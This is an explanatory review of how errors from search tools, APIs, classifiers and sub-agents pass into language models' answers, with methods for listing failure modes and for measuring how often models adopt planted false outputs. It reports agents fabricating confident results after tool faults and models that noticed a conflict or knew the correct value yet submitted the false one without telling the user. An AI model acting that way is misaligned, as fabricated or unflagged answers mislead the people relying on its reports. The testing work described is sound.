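# Checking the knowledge that other models and tools supply to a language model, and how their errors reach its answers

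## What providers are and how their output becomes part of an answer

A large language model is a program that reads text and produces a continuation of it, piece by piece. It gets most of its factual knowledge from the large body of text it was trained on, so that knowledge ends roughly where the training data ends. Developers therefore often connect the model to other systems that supply text while it works, such as a search engine, a calculator, a classifier for X-rays or a second language model. The model reads their output and bases its answer partly on it. This can make answers more current and more specialized, but it also means the model can repeat another system's mistakes in fluent prose.

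A *provider* is any model or tool whose output goes into another model's context as knowledge. The *receiver* is the language model that reads this output and writes the answer.

### Context, prompts, tools and retrieval

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines a model's context as the set of tokens (word fragments) that go into the model when it produces the next piece of text. The prompt is the part somebody wrote as an instruction or a question. The rest can include earlier messages, documents and tool results. Markers show the model where each part begins, but nothing in the format guarantees that a part is true.

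A language model cannot run a search or a program by itself, but it can write a request, known as a tool call, in a fixed format. In the process that Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes, the model's reply contains the request, the developer's application runs the operation and sends back the result, and the model continues from there. For some tools, including web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation instead.

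Retrieval means fetching stored text, usually passages from documents, and adding it to the context. A system can look up passages that resemble the question before the model starts, or run queries that the model writes as it works. Anthropic defines an "agent" as a language model that uses tools in a loop. A sub-agent is another agent that does part of the job in its own context. It may use tens of thousands of tokens, but the main agent receives only the summary it returns, which may be 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long.

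### One question, from request to answer

*Knowledge Card* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives a worked example of the whole path. The question asks for the senior senator from the birthplace of Tom Brady, the American football player. The system passes the question to the receiver with a prompt about whether more information is necessary. The receiver outputs "Yes" and, at the next prompt, identifies the state Brady is from as the missing information. Software compares that output with short descriptions of the available specialist models and picks the closest match. The specialist writes several passages, a filter keeps one, and the system pastes it into the context after the word "Knowledge". In the passage, Brady returns to his hometown of San Mateo, CA. When the system repeats the prompt about more information, the receiver outputs "No" and then answers the question.

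An error can enter at nearly every step. The receiver can output "No" at the start and answer from a faulty memory. It can request the wrong thing, or the software can match a sensible request to an unsuitable specialist. The specialist can place Brady's childhood in Ohio, in a sentence as fluent as the true one. That would be a *silent error*, a wrong output that looks like a normal result and comes with no error message. The filter can throw out the good passage and keep a bad one.

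Other faults are harder to see. The passage gives Brady's hometown, but the question asked for his birthplace. The two are the same for Brady but not for many other people, for whom a true statement about a hometown could lead to a wrong answer. The provider also didn't name a senator, so the receiver had to supply the name from its own training. California's senior senator at the time of the example was Dianne Feinstein, who died in September 2023, so a receiver with outdated training data would now give a wrong answer even though the passage was correct. The final answer alone therefore doesn't show whether the provider was right or, if the answer is wrong, which system failed.

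### From self-written background to specialist models

Slightly earlier, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) used one model's prose as background for another in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*. They had GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, write short statements about a question and gave these to an answering model, which in most tests was Google's T5 or a descendant of it. They gave GPT-3 five handwritten examples of useful statements. One example, for a question about how many wings penguins have, stated that birds have two wings and that a penguin is a kind of bird, leaving the answering model to infer that penguins have two wings.

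For most of the tests GPT-3 wrote 20 statements per question. The answering model then read the question once alone and once with each statement in front of it, and the system took the answer that reached the highest probability in any of these readings:

chosen answer = the *a* that maximizes, over all *m*, *p*(*a* | *k*ₘ, *q*)

Here *q* is the question, *k*ₘ is the *m*-th statement, and *k*₀ is empty. Accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points on three sets of commonsense questions without further training of the answering model. One of the corrected cases, from a fourth set, was the claim that golfers try to get a higher point total than others. The answering model alone labeled the claim true with near-certainty, but when given the statement that the lowest score wins, it labeled the claim false with the same near-certainty.

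The rule favors whichever statement makes the answering model most confident, even if that statement is false. Liu and colleagues had two experts label up to 100 statements that had changed T5's answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The experts judged 83% of them factually correct and 13% harmful. Of the statements that they called harmful and that had also misled the model, 86% were false. But the experts recognized only 39% of the misleading statements as harmful and rated 21% as helpful, so a careful human reader would have let many of them through.

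Size mattered as well. On one test the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 added 10.5 points as a writer of background, the 6.7-billion version added 5.0, and versions of 1.3 billion or fewer added nothing significant. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets.)

Feng and colleagues built their providers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Meta's OPT. They made 25 specialists by training copies of the model further, each on its own body of text, such as Wikipedia, biomedical literature, legal contracts or Yelp reviews. The specialists wrote passages, a set of selectors screened them, and the passages that passed went into the context of Codex, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model that outsiders could use but not retrain.

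The system has two modes. In "bottom-up" mode, every specialist writes on every question. With the published settings, this produces 75 passages per question, and three of them reach the receiver. In "top-down" mode, the receiver first indicates whether it needs help, as in the Brady example. If it does, only one specialist writes. Either matching software chooses the specialist ("automatic") or the receiver picks one from a list ("explicit").

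| Set-up | MMLU accuracy (%) | Misinformation, four classes (balanced accuracy, %) | Election winner, two choices (%) | 88 races the incumbent did not win (number correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 68.3 | 52.8 | 90.9 | 1 |
| Bottom-up | 70.7 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 63 |
| Top-down, automatic | 72.0 | 63.0 | 89.5 | 77 |
| Top-down, explicit | 72.8 | 69.4 | 91.9 | 42 |

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The rise from 68.3 to 72.8 put Codex just ahead of Flan-PaLM, a much larger Google model, at 72.2. The election figures come from questions about the 2022 US midterms, which took place after Codex's training data ended. One specialist had trained on news about those elections, and with its help Codex went from 1 correct answer to as many as 77 on the races that the incumbent did not win. These results supported the practice by showing that a small, cheap model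 could supply facts that a large one lacked, without any change to the large one.

The races are a favorable test, though, because outdated knowledge is almost bound to fail on them, so Codex had very few correct answers that outside help could spoil. Where Codex did better alone, the help sometimes lowered its accuracy. With only two candidates to choose from, Codex was right 90.9% of the time alone and 81.6% of the time with bottom-up use. Even among the 88 races, a new error could replace an old one. For Indiana's 2nd district, Codex alone answered Jackie Walorski, and with Knowledge Card it answered Jim Banks, who had not won there either.

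No mode is best in every column. Explicit selection leads on MMLU but comes last of the three on the 88 races. Feng and colleagues attribute the top-down lead on MMLU to mathematical questions that need no outside knowledge, and the strength of bottom-up use on misinformation to news articles that mix several fields. They also tried Liu's method on the full set of election questions, with Codex writing its own background. Exact-match accuracy fell from 55.1% to 45.0%, because a model with outdated knowledge writes outdated background and then answers from it.

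It is less clear how far the gains carry over to newer models. Feng, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran a simplified version in *MoCo*, a software library for combining language models. Three models each write a paragraph, and one model answers from all three paragraphs. With specialized models, this method averaged 0.471 over six kinds of task, against 0.549 for the best single model. With general-purpose models, it averaged 0.534 against 0.582. In both groups, it did better than the best single model on reasoning but worse on general question answering.

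This doesn't overturn the 2023 figures, because the library adapts each method's core idea and is not presented as a reproduction of the original. Its description of this method also doesn't mention screening the paragraphs. The result fits a simple reading of the earlier work, that background text helps when the provider has information the receiver lacks. General-purpose models of similar size probably have much of the same information.

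### Providers in current systems

In medicine, Nath, Li and colleagues (2024) built *VILA-M3*, a model that reads medical images and text and can trigger specialist models by writing a keyword. For a chest X-ray, a group of classifiers returns a list of yes/no statements covering 18 diseases. The list enters the context as another user message, so the classifiers' output arrives in the same form as a doctor's own words. A "yes" also doesn't show whether the underlying score was close to the cutoff.

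*RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) uses many more providers. Its agent, a language model with 14 billion parameters, works through a nine-part checklist for a chest CT scan. It has ten tools, including a classifier, a model that outlines organs and models that answer questions about the images. The agent keeps running notes that link each finding to the tool output it came from.

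The agent's reports scored 5.8 points higher in macro-F1 than those of CT-Chat, a single model that reads the scan and writes a report directly. Macro-F1 penalizes both missed and invented findings. Roschewitz and colleagues report a relative gain of 35.4%, which implies a rise from a low base of about 16 out of 100 to about 22. CT-Chat is also one of the agent's ten tools. It writes the agent's first draft and answers some of the questions the agent uses to check that draft.

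Search tools used to return links and extracts. Some now also return a written answer, so the receiver reads one model's account of several pages. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined this in AI-Q, an open system from Nvidia that writes long research reports. Its search service, Tavily, returns extracts from the top three pages for each query and an answer composed from them. The extracts had mistakes in 3.8% of cases, compared with 62.0% of sentences in the composed answers.

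The gap is partly due to how errors are defined. A verbatim extract can only go wrong by leaving out necessary context, while a composed sentence counts as mistaken if its inputs don't fully support it or if its citations are missing or incomplete. The 62.0% figure therefore doesn't measure how many sentences are false. The labels also came from an automated judge, and they matched those of human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. Even allowing for these limitations, a composed answer needs more checking than the passages it draws on.

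Summaries of a single page were much more accurate, though their accuracy depended heavily on the model that wrote them. Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in 0.9% of the sentences that GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote in one system, and in 14.9% of those that the open model gpt-oss-20b wrote for nearly the same task in another.

A sub-agent that reports on documents gives the receiving model the least evidence for checking its claims. In one task from *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song et al., 2026), a model had to summarize three named documents with help from a sub-agent, which returned five sentences on each document and none of the source text. The researchers deliberately altered some of these reports. One said that the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, uses convolution, when the original paper uses attention. A model could catch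 that error from memory because the paper is famous, but it would have nothing to check a report's five sentences against if a document was published after the model's training ended.

### The two quantities that matter

How much harm a provider does depends on how often it is wrong and on what the receiver does with its errors. The receiver may repeat a false item, set it aside, or pass it on with a warning. Yang and colleagues call the share of cases in which the receiver repeats the item the adoption rate. They call this share the override rate when it is measured only on questions the receiver answers correctly on its own.

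Suppose a search tool is wrong on 10% of queries, and the language model that receives its output repeats the error in 60% of those cases. Then 6% of all answers contain the tool's error, and halving either rate halves that figure. Testers can measure the tool's error rate by comparing its output with known answers on the kind of query it will get in use, and the model's rate by giving it false input and recording what it writes. The estimate is accurate only if the false input resembles the tool's real errors. If the false input is easier to spot, the true figure will be higher than 6%.

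## List the ways a provider can be wrong

A provider's measured error rate depends on which errors the tester looks for. A search tool can answer every simple question correctly and still cut every long list short. The work therefore starts with an error inventory, a list of the ways each provider can put something false or misleading into the receiver's context. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls such a mechanism a failure mode and distinguishes it from a risk, which also includes how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do. An inventory lists the failure modes, and their rates are measured later.

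### Input, context and tool

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, trace wrong outputs to three places. The input is what the tool receives, such as a search query or a photograph. The context is whatever else the tool needs to know about the situation, for example what is inside a closed cupboard that a household robot has to search. (This is a broader use of the word than the text a language model reads.) The third place is the tool itself, which can make mistakes even with perfect input and context. In symbols:

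d(*i*, *I*) < *ε*₁ and d(*c*, *C*) < *ε*₂ and d(*t*, *T*) < *ε*₃ ⟹ d(*o*, *O*) < *ε*

Here *i*, *c* and *t* are the actual input, context and tool, *o* is the actual output, and the capital letters are the correct versions. The function d measures the distance between two things, and each *ε* is the largest distance that does no harm. Sun and colleagues leave d abstract, so whoever writes the inventory has to decide how far is too far. For a count of patients, any difference above 1% might be too far.

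The paper's text treats the three conditions as necessary, but the formula only makes them sufficient. The weaker reading is safer because a faulty tool can produce a correct output by luck. For example, if a database ignores a filter for human samples but all its samples happen to be human, the count is still right, and a test with that request would miss the fault.

The limit on the output comes from the task. An output is too far off when it makes the final result worse:

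d(*o*, *O*) > *ε* ⟹ score of the answer based on *o* < score of the answer based on *O*

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated household robot. An object detector, a program that names the things in an image, mislabels a tomato as an apple, and the program that plans the robot's movements uses that label. The error is critical because the task involves that object, while a mistake about bread in the same kitchen would do little harm. So the same wrong label can belong in the inventory for one use of a detector but not for another.

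It's best to decide in advance which mistakes matter for the task, because models judged this poorly when Sun and colleagues tested them. They showed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of 2024, outputs from the detector and told them to accept mistakes that did not affect the task. The models still often rejected acceptable outputs, including ones with no mistakes.

### Making the inventory

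Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited 15 biological databases and similar resources that an agent could use. Two layers of software, an API and a wrapper, stood between each database and the agent, and both can lose information. The API lets other programs request data from the database. The wrapper turns the agent's tool call into an API request and passes on some or all of the reply. The method below adapts their audit and uses the three-way division by Sun and colleagues as its second step.

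1. Draw the path from the original data to the receiver, with every API, wrapper and model on the way.
2. For each provider, write down what could go wrong with its input, its context and the tool itself. Documentation, release notes and users' bug reports help here, as do differences between a database's website and its API.
3. Cross out faults that could not change an answer in the intended use.
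4. Try to produce each remaining fault with real requests that have known answers.
5. Note what the receiver gets when the fault occurs, and write down a check that would reveal it.

Singh and colleagues had a language model propose suspected faults, then sent at least three ordinary scientific questions for each. None of the questions told the agent to look for missing data, since that would have changed the behavior under test. Two of the researchers then checked 198 test cases by hand and confirmed 91 failures. Every test case started from a suspected fault, so these counts don't give a failure rate. Of the failures, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper, so testing the database and the language model separately would have missed most of them.

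### Specialist language models and the pages they write

A specialist language model can invent facts, drift off the question or write from outdated knowledge. In Knowledge Card, Feng and colleagues built filters against the first two problems. The passage that gave Tom Brady's hometown instead of his birthplace is a mild case of drift, which a relevance filter could easily miss. Feng and colleagues also point out that a fact-checking tool may find no support for a recent true statement, so a strict filter against invention can throw out the facts that a specialist was added to supply.

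A provider that is an agent with its own tools is also likely to invent results. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6–26% of runs with a tool fault ended in a confident, made-up result. A receiver would get that result with no report of the fault.

An ordinary web search can also return text written by a language model. The best-documented case is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written and edited by a language model and launched by Elon Musk's company xAI in October 2025. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes an entry that falsely claimed DiResta's team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. DiResta presents the claim as a hallucination, but the entry had a source for it, and the source was wrong. Checking only whether the claim had a citation would not have caught the error.

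The encyclopedia also went stale without notice. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) first checked whether it covered a recent, undisputed event, a test that works for almost any provider. SpaceX had sold shares to the public on June 12, but its entry did not mention this. They then compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24, 2026, and found no change in the text of any of them.

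DiResta and Robertson report that the web analytics firm Ahrefs counted roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million. Ahrefs published the count in March, before the freeze, so it shows that assistants were relying on AI-written pages but doesn't measure how many outdated statements they repeated. Updates had resumed by September 30, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). In November, *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) gave the site some credit for finding obscure facts but was critical overall.

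### Classifiers

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, which causes problems when a case is unlike anything in its training data. The detector that Sun and colleagues studied has a fixed list of household objects, so it can only miss any other object or give it a name from the list. Similarly, the chest X-ray classifiers in VILA-M3 report on only 18 diseases. If a patient has a different disease, every answer could correctly be "no" and still suggest to the receiver that the chest is healthy.

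Detectors can also fail to recognize familiar objects. Sun and colleagues list poor lighting and camera noise among the causes of error, and they warn that detectors tend to miss small things such as keys and credit cards. Their detector also dropped every object with a confidence score below 60 out of 100. In one of their examples, a dining table scored 47, so the planning program did not receive it as a detected object. Passing on the labels of low-scoring objects along with their scores would keep those objects available to the program.

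### Summaries from sub-agents

A sub-agent can leave information out of its report or change what the information means. Reid and colleagues give an invented but plausible example of changed meaning. One agent reports that an electrical substation is "stable", which by its standards correctly describes a substation that is no longer about to fail. By a second agent's standards, "stable" means repaired, so it tells the public to use power normally, which causes another blackout.

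Singh and colleagues found that an agent had misread a score from the ChIP-Atlas database, which scores regions of the genome by the strength of the evidence for them. The score is −10 × log₁₀(*Q*), where *Q* estimates the share of false positives among findings at least that strong. A score of 20 means a *Q* of 0.01, or about one false positive in a hundred, and a score of 50 means a *Q* of 0.00001. The agent received valid data but described the score as a general measure of confidence. Anyone who then took it for a percentage would wrongly read 20 as weak evidence. If this agent had been reporting to another model, it would have passed on only the misreading.

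Omission is harder to spot in a summary, because the text reads as complete without the missing part. In the audit, the API of EMDB, an archive of electron microscope data, capped the number of results, and the agent's answer presented the capped results as complete. Hirsch and colleagues counted mistakes in page summaries, and their findings suggest that any inventory covering a summarizing model should include such faults.

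### Search tools and databases

The most common type of problem Singh and colleagues found was missing data or fields, with 38 occurrences. For example, the website of AMPSphere, a database of small proteins that may kill microbes, shows how likely each protein is to kill microbes and to damage blood cells, but the database's API omits both figures. An agent using the API could recommend a protein without any sign that a toxicity estimate exists. Some searches also return near matches. The search in ChIP-Atlas, for instance, could not distinguish a protein from its chemically modified form, which can behave differently in a cell.

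Truncation is just as easy to overlook. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked public research APIs for more records per page than the APIs allow. Six of the 14 APIs they could test returned a shorter page than requested, with a success code and no error message.

The provider can also give a correct answer to a request that the receiver worded badly. Dip and colleagues sent 15 APIs plausible but wrong filter names, such as "organism=human" where the database expects "human[orgn]". Ten of the APIs ignored at least one wrong name and returned the count for everything, which was up to 691 times too large. Three silently dropped a filter when its value contained a typing error, such as an impossible date. The counts were accurate for the request as the API interpreted it, so testing the database's contents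 would not reveal the error.

These figures show how many APIs can fail in this way, not how often agents send bad requests. A small error in the documentation can be enough to cause a bad request. When Dip and colleagues changed a single filter name in the documentation of nine real APIs, agents without protection gave wrong counts in 89.8% of runs.

### Loud and silent errors

An error is loud if it comes with a message, such as a notice that a request timed out, and silent if it doesn't, such as a wrong sum from a calculator that Sun and colleagues broke on purpose. Whether an error is loud or silent often depends on the provider's design. Five of the 15 APIs rejected a misnamed filter, while the other ten gave no error message.

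Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how much an explicit error message helps models notice a fault. Six models worked through tasks such as booking travel, and software introduced one fault per run. Some faults produced an explicit error, while others changed the content of a result but kept its form, for instance by shifting a number 20–60% from its true value. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs with no added fault, partly because the simulated services produce errors of their own, so the real rate of noticing wrong values is probably well below 58.8%. A language model labeled the runs and agreed with a human on 85.9% of a sample.

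*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly finds that whether agents make up a value depends almost entirely on whether the tool's reply indicates the failure.

Ordinary software can catch a loud error by looking for the error code, but a silent error may leave no sign in the reply, however carefully a model reads it. Dip and colleagues tested this with a simulated 400-record catalog that returned wrong counts. Seven open models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs, and three newer OpenAI models did so in 70.2%. When another language model judged each result and the results it rejected were blocked, 70.8% of the open models' answers were still wrong. That figure fell to 6.1% when the judge could also see the results of extra queries to the catalog.

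The extra queries test whether counts add up. Suppose a catalog holds 150 blood samples, 60 from women and 90 from men. The count of samples from women plus the count of those not from women must equal the total of 150. If the catalog ignores the filter for sex, it returns 150 for each of the first two queries, and they add up to 300. A simpler check is to change a filter's value and see whether the count changes. In the tests on real APIs, this check caught 26 of 28 ignored filter names.

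Neither check would detect that a catalog is a year out of date, because the old counts also add up. Comparing filter names against the API's published list catches a wrong name but not a typo in a value. Each silent fault therefore needs its own line in the inventory, with a check whose result would change if that fault were present.

### An inventory for one imagined system

An assistant that helps hospital doctors find clinical trials for patients with lung disease might have four providers: a trial registry with search filters, a classifier that checks chest X-rays for 18 diseases, a small language model trained on medical texts, and a sub-agent that summarizes trial protocols. Only one of the faults below is sure to produce an error message.

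| Fault | Visible sign | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The registry does not respond in time | Error message | Repeat the request once, then tell the doctor that the search failed |
| The registry ignores a misnamed age filter | None; the count looks normal | Change the age and see whether the count changes |
| The registry returns the first 100 of 340 trials | None, unless the reply includes the total | Compare the length of the list with the total and request the remaining pages |
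| The registry lists a trial as open after it has closed | Perhaps an old "last updated" date | Show the date with the record; compare a sample with the trial sponsors' own pages |
| The assistant sends the wrong age for the patient | None; the results are correct for that age | Compare the request with the patient's record before sending it |
| The patient has a disease outside the classifier's 18 | "No" for every disease | Add the list of covered diseases to each result; test with X-rays of other diseases |
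| The X-ray is of a child, and the classifier trained on adults | None; the answers look normal | Compare the patient's age with the classifier's documentation before using it |
| The language model invents a drug interaction | None; the sentence is fluent | Look up the interaction in a drug reference and read the entry |
| The language model describes a similar drug | A different drug name in the passage | Match the name in the passage with the name in the request |
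| The language model recommends a treatment that guidelines have dropped | None, unless it gives a date | Ask about several guidelines that changed recently |
| The sub-agent leaves out a rule that excludes the patient | None; the summary reads as complete | Require an entry for every exclusion rule and count them against the protocol |
| The sub-agent turns "may be eligible" into "is eligible" | None in the summary alone | Return the original sentence with each claim and compare the wording |

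## Test how often the receiving model adopts a false answer

An inventory lists the errors a provider can make, but the harm also depends on how the receiving model handles them. Ordinary use reveals little about this because nobody knows at the time which outputs are false. Testers therefore plant false outputs for questions with known answers and count how often the errors reappear in the receiving model's final answers.

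### The procedure

The steps below mostly follow Yang and colleagues. They asked models, for example, which animal first orbited the Earth. The right answer is Laika, a dog, but some models answered Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results.

1. Ask the receiver each question several times without the provider. Yang and colleagues asked three times and required at least two right answers, which keeps out some lucky guesses.
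2. Let the receiver call the provider as it would in normal use, and save the real output.
3. Replace the answer in that output with a false one and leave the rest alone. Choose the false answer in advance, so that every model gets the same one, and check that it isn't just another wording of the right answer.
4. Send the edited output back through the provider's usual channel, and log exactly what the receiver got.
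5. Run the same questions with the unedited output.
6. Score the final answers, counting only runs in which the false item arrived.

The runs with false output give the adoption rate and, on questions the receiver can answer unaided, the override rate. The runs with unedited output give the receiver's accuracy with correct output.

Suppose a tester plants errors in 200 questions, and 160 of the errors reach the receiver, which repeats 80. The adoption rate is 80 out of 160, or 50%. If the receiver could answer 100 of those 160 questions unaided but repeated the error on 40 of them, the override rate is 40%. With 100 questions and a rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. Halving that margin takes 400 questions.

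The override rate matters because a receiver can do little but rely on its provider for facts it lacks. Accuracy with correct output matters because a receiver that ignored its provider would never adopt an error but would also get no benefit from it. Models do sometimes ignore correct output. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined wrong answers from four models on four sets of math problems. For every model on every set, at least 15% of the errors came from the model keeping its own result when the tool's was right.

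In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue against collecting the unaided answers with a separate prompt without tools, since any difference in the results could then come from the prompt. They kept the same instructions and sequence of actions, and had the tool return no evidence. On questions that require combining facts from several pages, GPT-4o scored 65.8 out of 100 with correct search results, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with text from the wrong pages.

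Their control also has a weakness. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored only 2.9 without evidence, perhaps partly because it had trouble with a search tool that never returns anything useful. Running both kinds of control would show how much the setting matters.

### Adoption and override in 14 models

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with three providers. They used 418 factual questions to test web search, and the models wrote their own queries. Another language model then rewrote the search results to remove the right answer and support a false one.

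The sub-agent summarized 45 documents: 15 well-known papers, 15 papers published after every model's training data ended, and 15 nineteenth-century novels. The code executor, which runs short programs, handled 300 arithmetic problems. For each problem, software multiplied every number in the executor's output by a fixed factor, and in half of the problems it also reversed the sign.

The researchers also varied how believable the errors were. When the question was who is chancellor of Germany, the false answer in the search results could be the former chancellor Olaf Scholz, the number 11 (the answer to another question) or an invented person called Teslan Fengrave.

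| Provider | False item | Adoption (%) | Override (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Once true, or easily confused with the right answer | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Search | Right answer to a different question | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Search | Invented name, or absurd number or date | 36.9 | 26.8 |
| Sub-agent | A main claim replaced with a false one | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Sub-agent | A false claim added to the true ones | 27.3 | 19.9 |
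| Code executor | Number multiplied or divided by 1.01 to 2 | 35.5 | 33.5 |
| Code executor | Number multiplied or divided by 2.01 to 101 | 24.5 | 22.7 |

These are averages over the 14 models. The models adopted the plausible errors (the first row for each provider) most often, but in some runs they even accepted "11" as the name of a chancellor. They adopted invented names and absurd values almost three times as often as answers to other questions, probably because an invented name is at least the right kind of answer.

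The override rate was 53.9% for facts that never change, such as Laika's flight, and 56.1% for fast-changing ones. All 14 models had named Laika unaided. A model can reasonably prefer five agreeing search results to its own memory when a fact may have changed, since the search is usually more up to date, but that reason doesn't apply to permanent facts, and even less to arithmetic. GPT-5.4 mini got 93.1% of the problems right on its own, yet adopted the altered number on 49.1% of those it could solve.

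The averages also depend on the mix of errors. The models adopted the altered number in 56.3% of runs when it kept its sign, but in 14.7% when the sign was reversed. A test without reversed signs would have produced a much higher average for the same models. Adoption also varied by operation. It was 13.0% for addition and 57.1% for logarithms, which are harder to check by estimation.

A model that resists one provider's errors may still adopt another's. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the plausible errors from the code executor and 67.7% of those from search. Larger models generally adopted errors less often, but not with every tool.

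To see whether stronger models do better, the researchers ran the plausible search errors on 90 of the questions with four frontier models.

| Model | Right unaided (%) | Adoption (%) | Override (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3 | 52.0 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9 | 59.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6 | 49.2 | 40.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0 | 48.9 | 34.9 |

The override rates are lower than the 56.4% average for the 14 models, but each question was run only once with no provider and once with the false results, and the margins are wide. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5 runs from 13.6% to 54.5%, so the table can't be used to rank the four models. It still shows that frontier models of 2026 gave up correct answers in a substantial share of cases.

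### Longer tasks and two providers at once

Yang and colleagues also tried three tasks harder than single questions, with three to seven models each. The override rate was 47.3% on questions that need two to four search steps and 21.4% on arithmetic word problems. On the word problems, adoption rates ranged from 1.7% for Gemma-4-12B to 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The third task produced the highest figures in the study. A sub-agent read a long document and wrote a report of eight to ten sentences, which the receiver used to answer a multiple-choice question. With one decisive sentence altered, adoption was 94.7% and override 91.9%. The override figure is hard to interpret because the models couldn't see the document without the sub-agent. They still chose the right one of four options 40.3% of the time, so some of their correct unaided answers were probably guesses. The adoption figure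 is still a serious warning for anyone who delegates reading, since the receiver had almost no other information.

In a final set of 54 tasks, six models had to find a literary fact, look up a matching number in a table and do a calculation with it. When both providers returned correct output, accuracy was 98.8% with a sub-agent and a code executor, and 98.4% with search and a code executor. When both returned plausible errors, accuracy fell to 26.2% and 19.8%, respectively. Override rates were around half or higher for both the facts and the calculations.

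### Doubts that never reach the user

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can show whether a model that repeated an error had any sign that something was wrong. Yang and colleagues had a language model read the final reasoning of six models in runs that ended with a plausible error. Two Qwen models provided their full reasoning. When they adopted a wrong number from the code executor, 87.9% and 96.0% of their reasoning texts mentioned a conflict, and 73.0% and 64.2% contained the correct value even though the model submitted the wrong one.

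With search, the same two models mentioned a conflict in 49.9% and 59.3% of the runs where they adopted the false answer. The figures for two small GPT models were only 4.1% to 14.6% across both tools, but OpenAI provides summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text, and the summaries could have left out a mention of the conflict. The Gemini figures for the code executor are based on three and five readable summaries, too few to be useful.

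The label "conflict" is also broad, since it includes remarks about rounding and formatting. In a check on search runs, the automated reader found somewhat more conflicts than human annotators did. The mentions of the correct value are stronger evidence.

Across all grades of error in search and code execution, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a false item warned the user about it. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer-30B, which gave a warning in 53.3% of the search runs where it adopted the false item. Without Muse, the share was 1.5%. The models often made extra tool calls after a false result, especially with the code executor, so some of them seem to have reacted to the problem without reporting it.

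A model may also detect a fault without getting a corrected value. *RITE* (2026) tested shopping agents on silent tool errors, and the models detected the error in only 21% to 34% of runs. In 57.8% of the runs where they detected it, the latest value from the affected tool was still the false one.

### A test on medical images

In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) asked whether the apparent source of an error matters. They gave four Claude models 20 yes/no questions about radiology images from a public collection. Each model answered first from the image alone, then again after receiving a false finding made by reversing the true one.

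In one condition, the finding came from an image-analysis tool that the model could choose to call, and in the other it was a sentence quoted from a radiologist. Roy and colleagues measured the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. They call this the commission-error rate, a term from research on how people use automation, and it is nearly the same as the override rate.

Dratsch and colleagues ran an earlier test of this kind on people, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers.

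| Model | Cases right at first | Wrong after the tool's finding (%) | Same, only where the model called the tool (%) | Wrong after the radiologist's finding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83.3 | 88.2 | 88.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 42.9 | 46.2 | 85.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20.0 | 37.5 | 86.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 76.9 |

Opus 5 changed 1 of its 13 correct answers after the tool's finding and 10 of 13 after the radiologist's. Whenever a model changed a correct answer after the tool's finding, it also changed that answer after the radiologist's. After correction for four comparisons, the difference between the tool and the radiologist was statistically significant for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 but not for the two older models.

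Roy and colleagues state that their design can't show that the models defer to human experts. The radiologist's finding differed from the tool's in form as well as label. It was prose instead of structured data, it was in the user's message, and the model received it without requesting it. The models may instead defer to whatever a user's message asserts. Testing a machine's finding in the user's message and a radiologist's finding returned by a tool would separate the two explanations.

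Opus 5 had a good result with the tool, but it seems to have largely ignored the tool, since it gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false. Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer either way in only 4 of 20 cases. Without the tool, Haiku was right most often, at 90.0%, and Opus least often, at 72.2%, so better reading of the images doesn't explain why Opus's answers changed less.

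The models justified each answer in one sentence. When an answer became wrong, this sentence almost never mentioned a disagreement, and most cited the image instead. In one case, Opus 5 first described a diaphragm with a normal dome shape and then, after the radiologist's claim, reported that the dome shape was gone. Someone reading only the second explanation would think the model had judged the image independently. A single language model labeled these explanations, and no human checked the labels.

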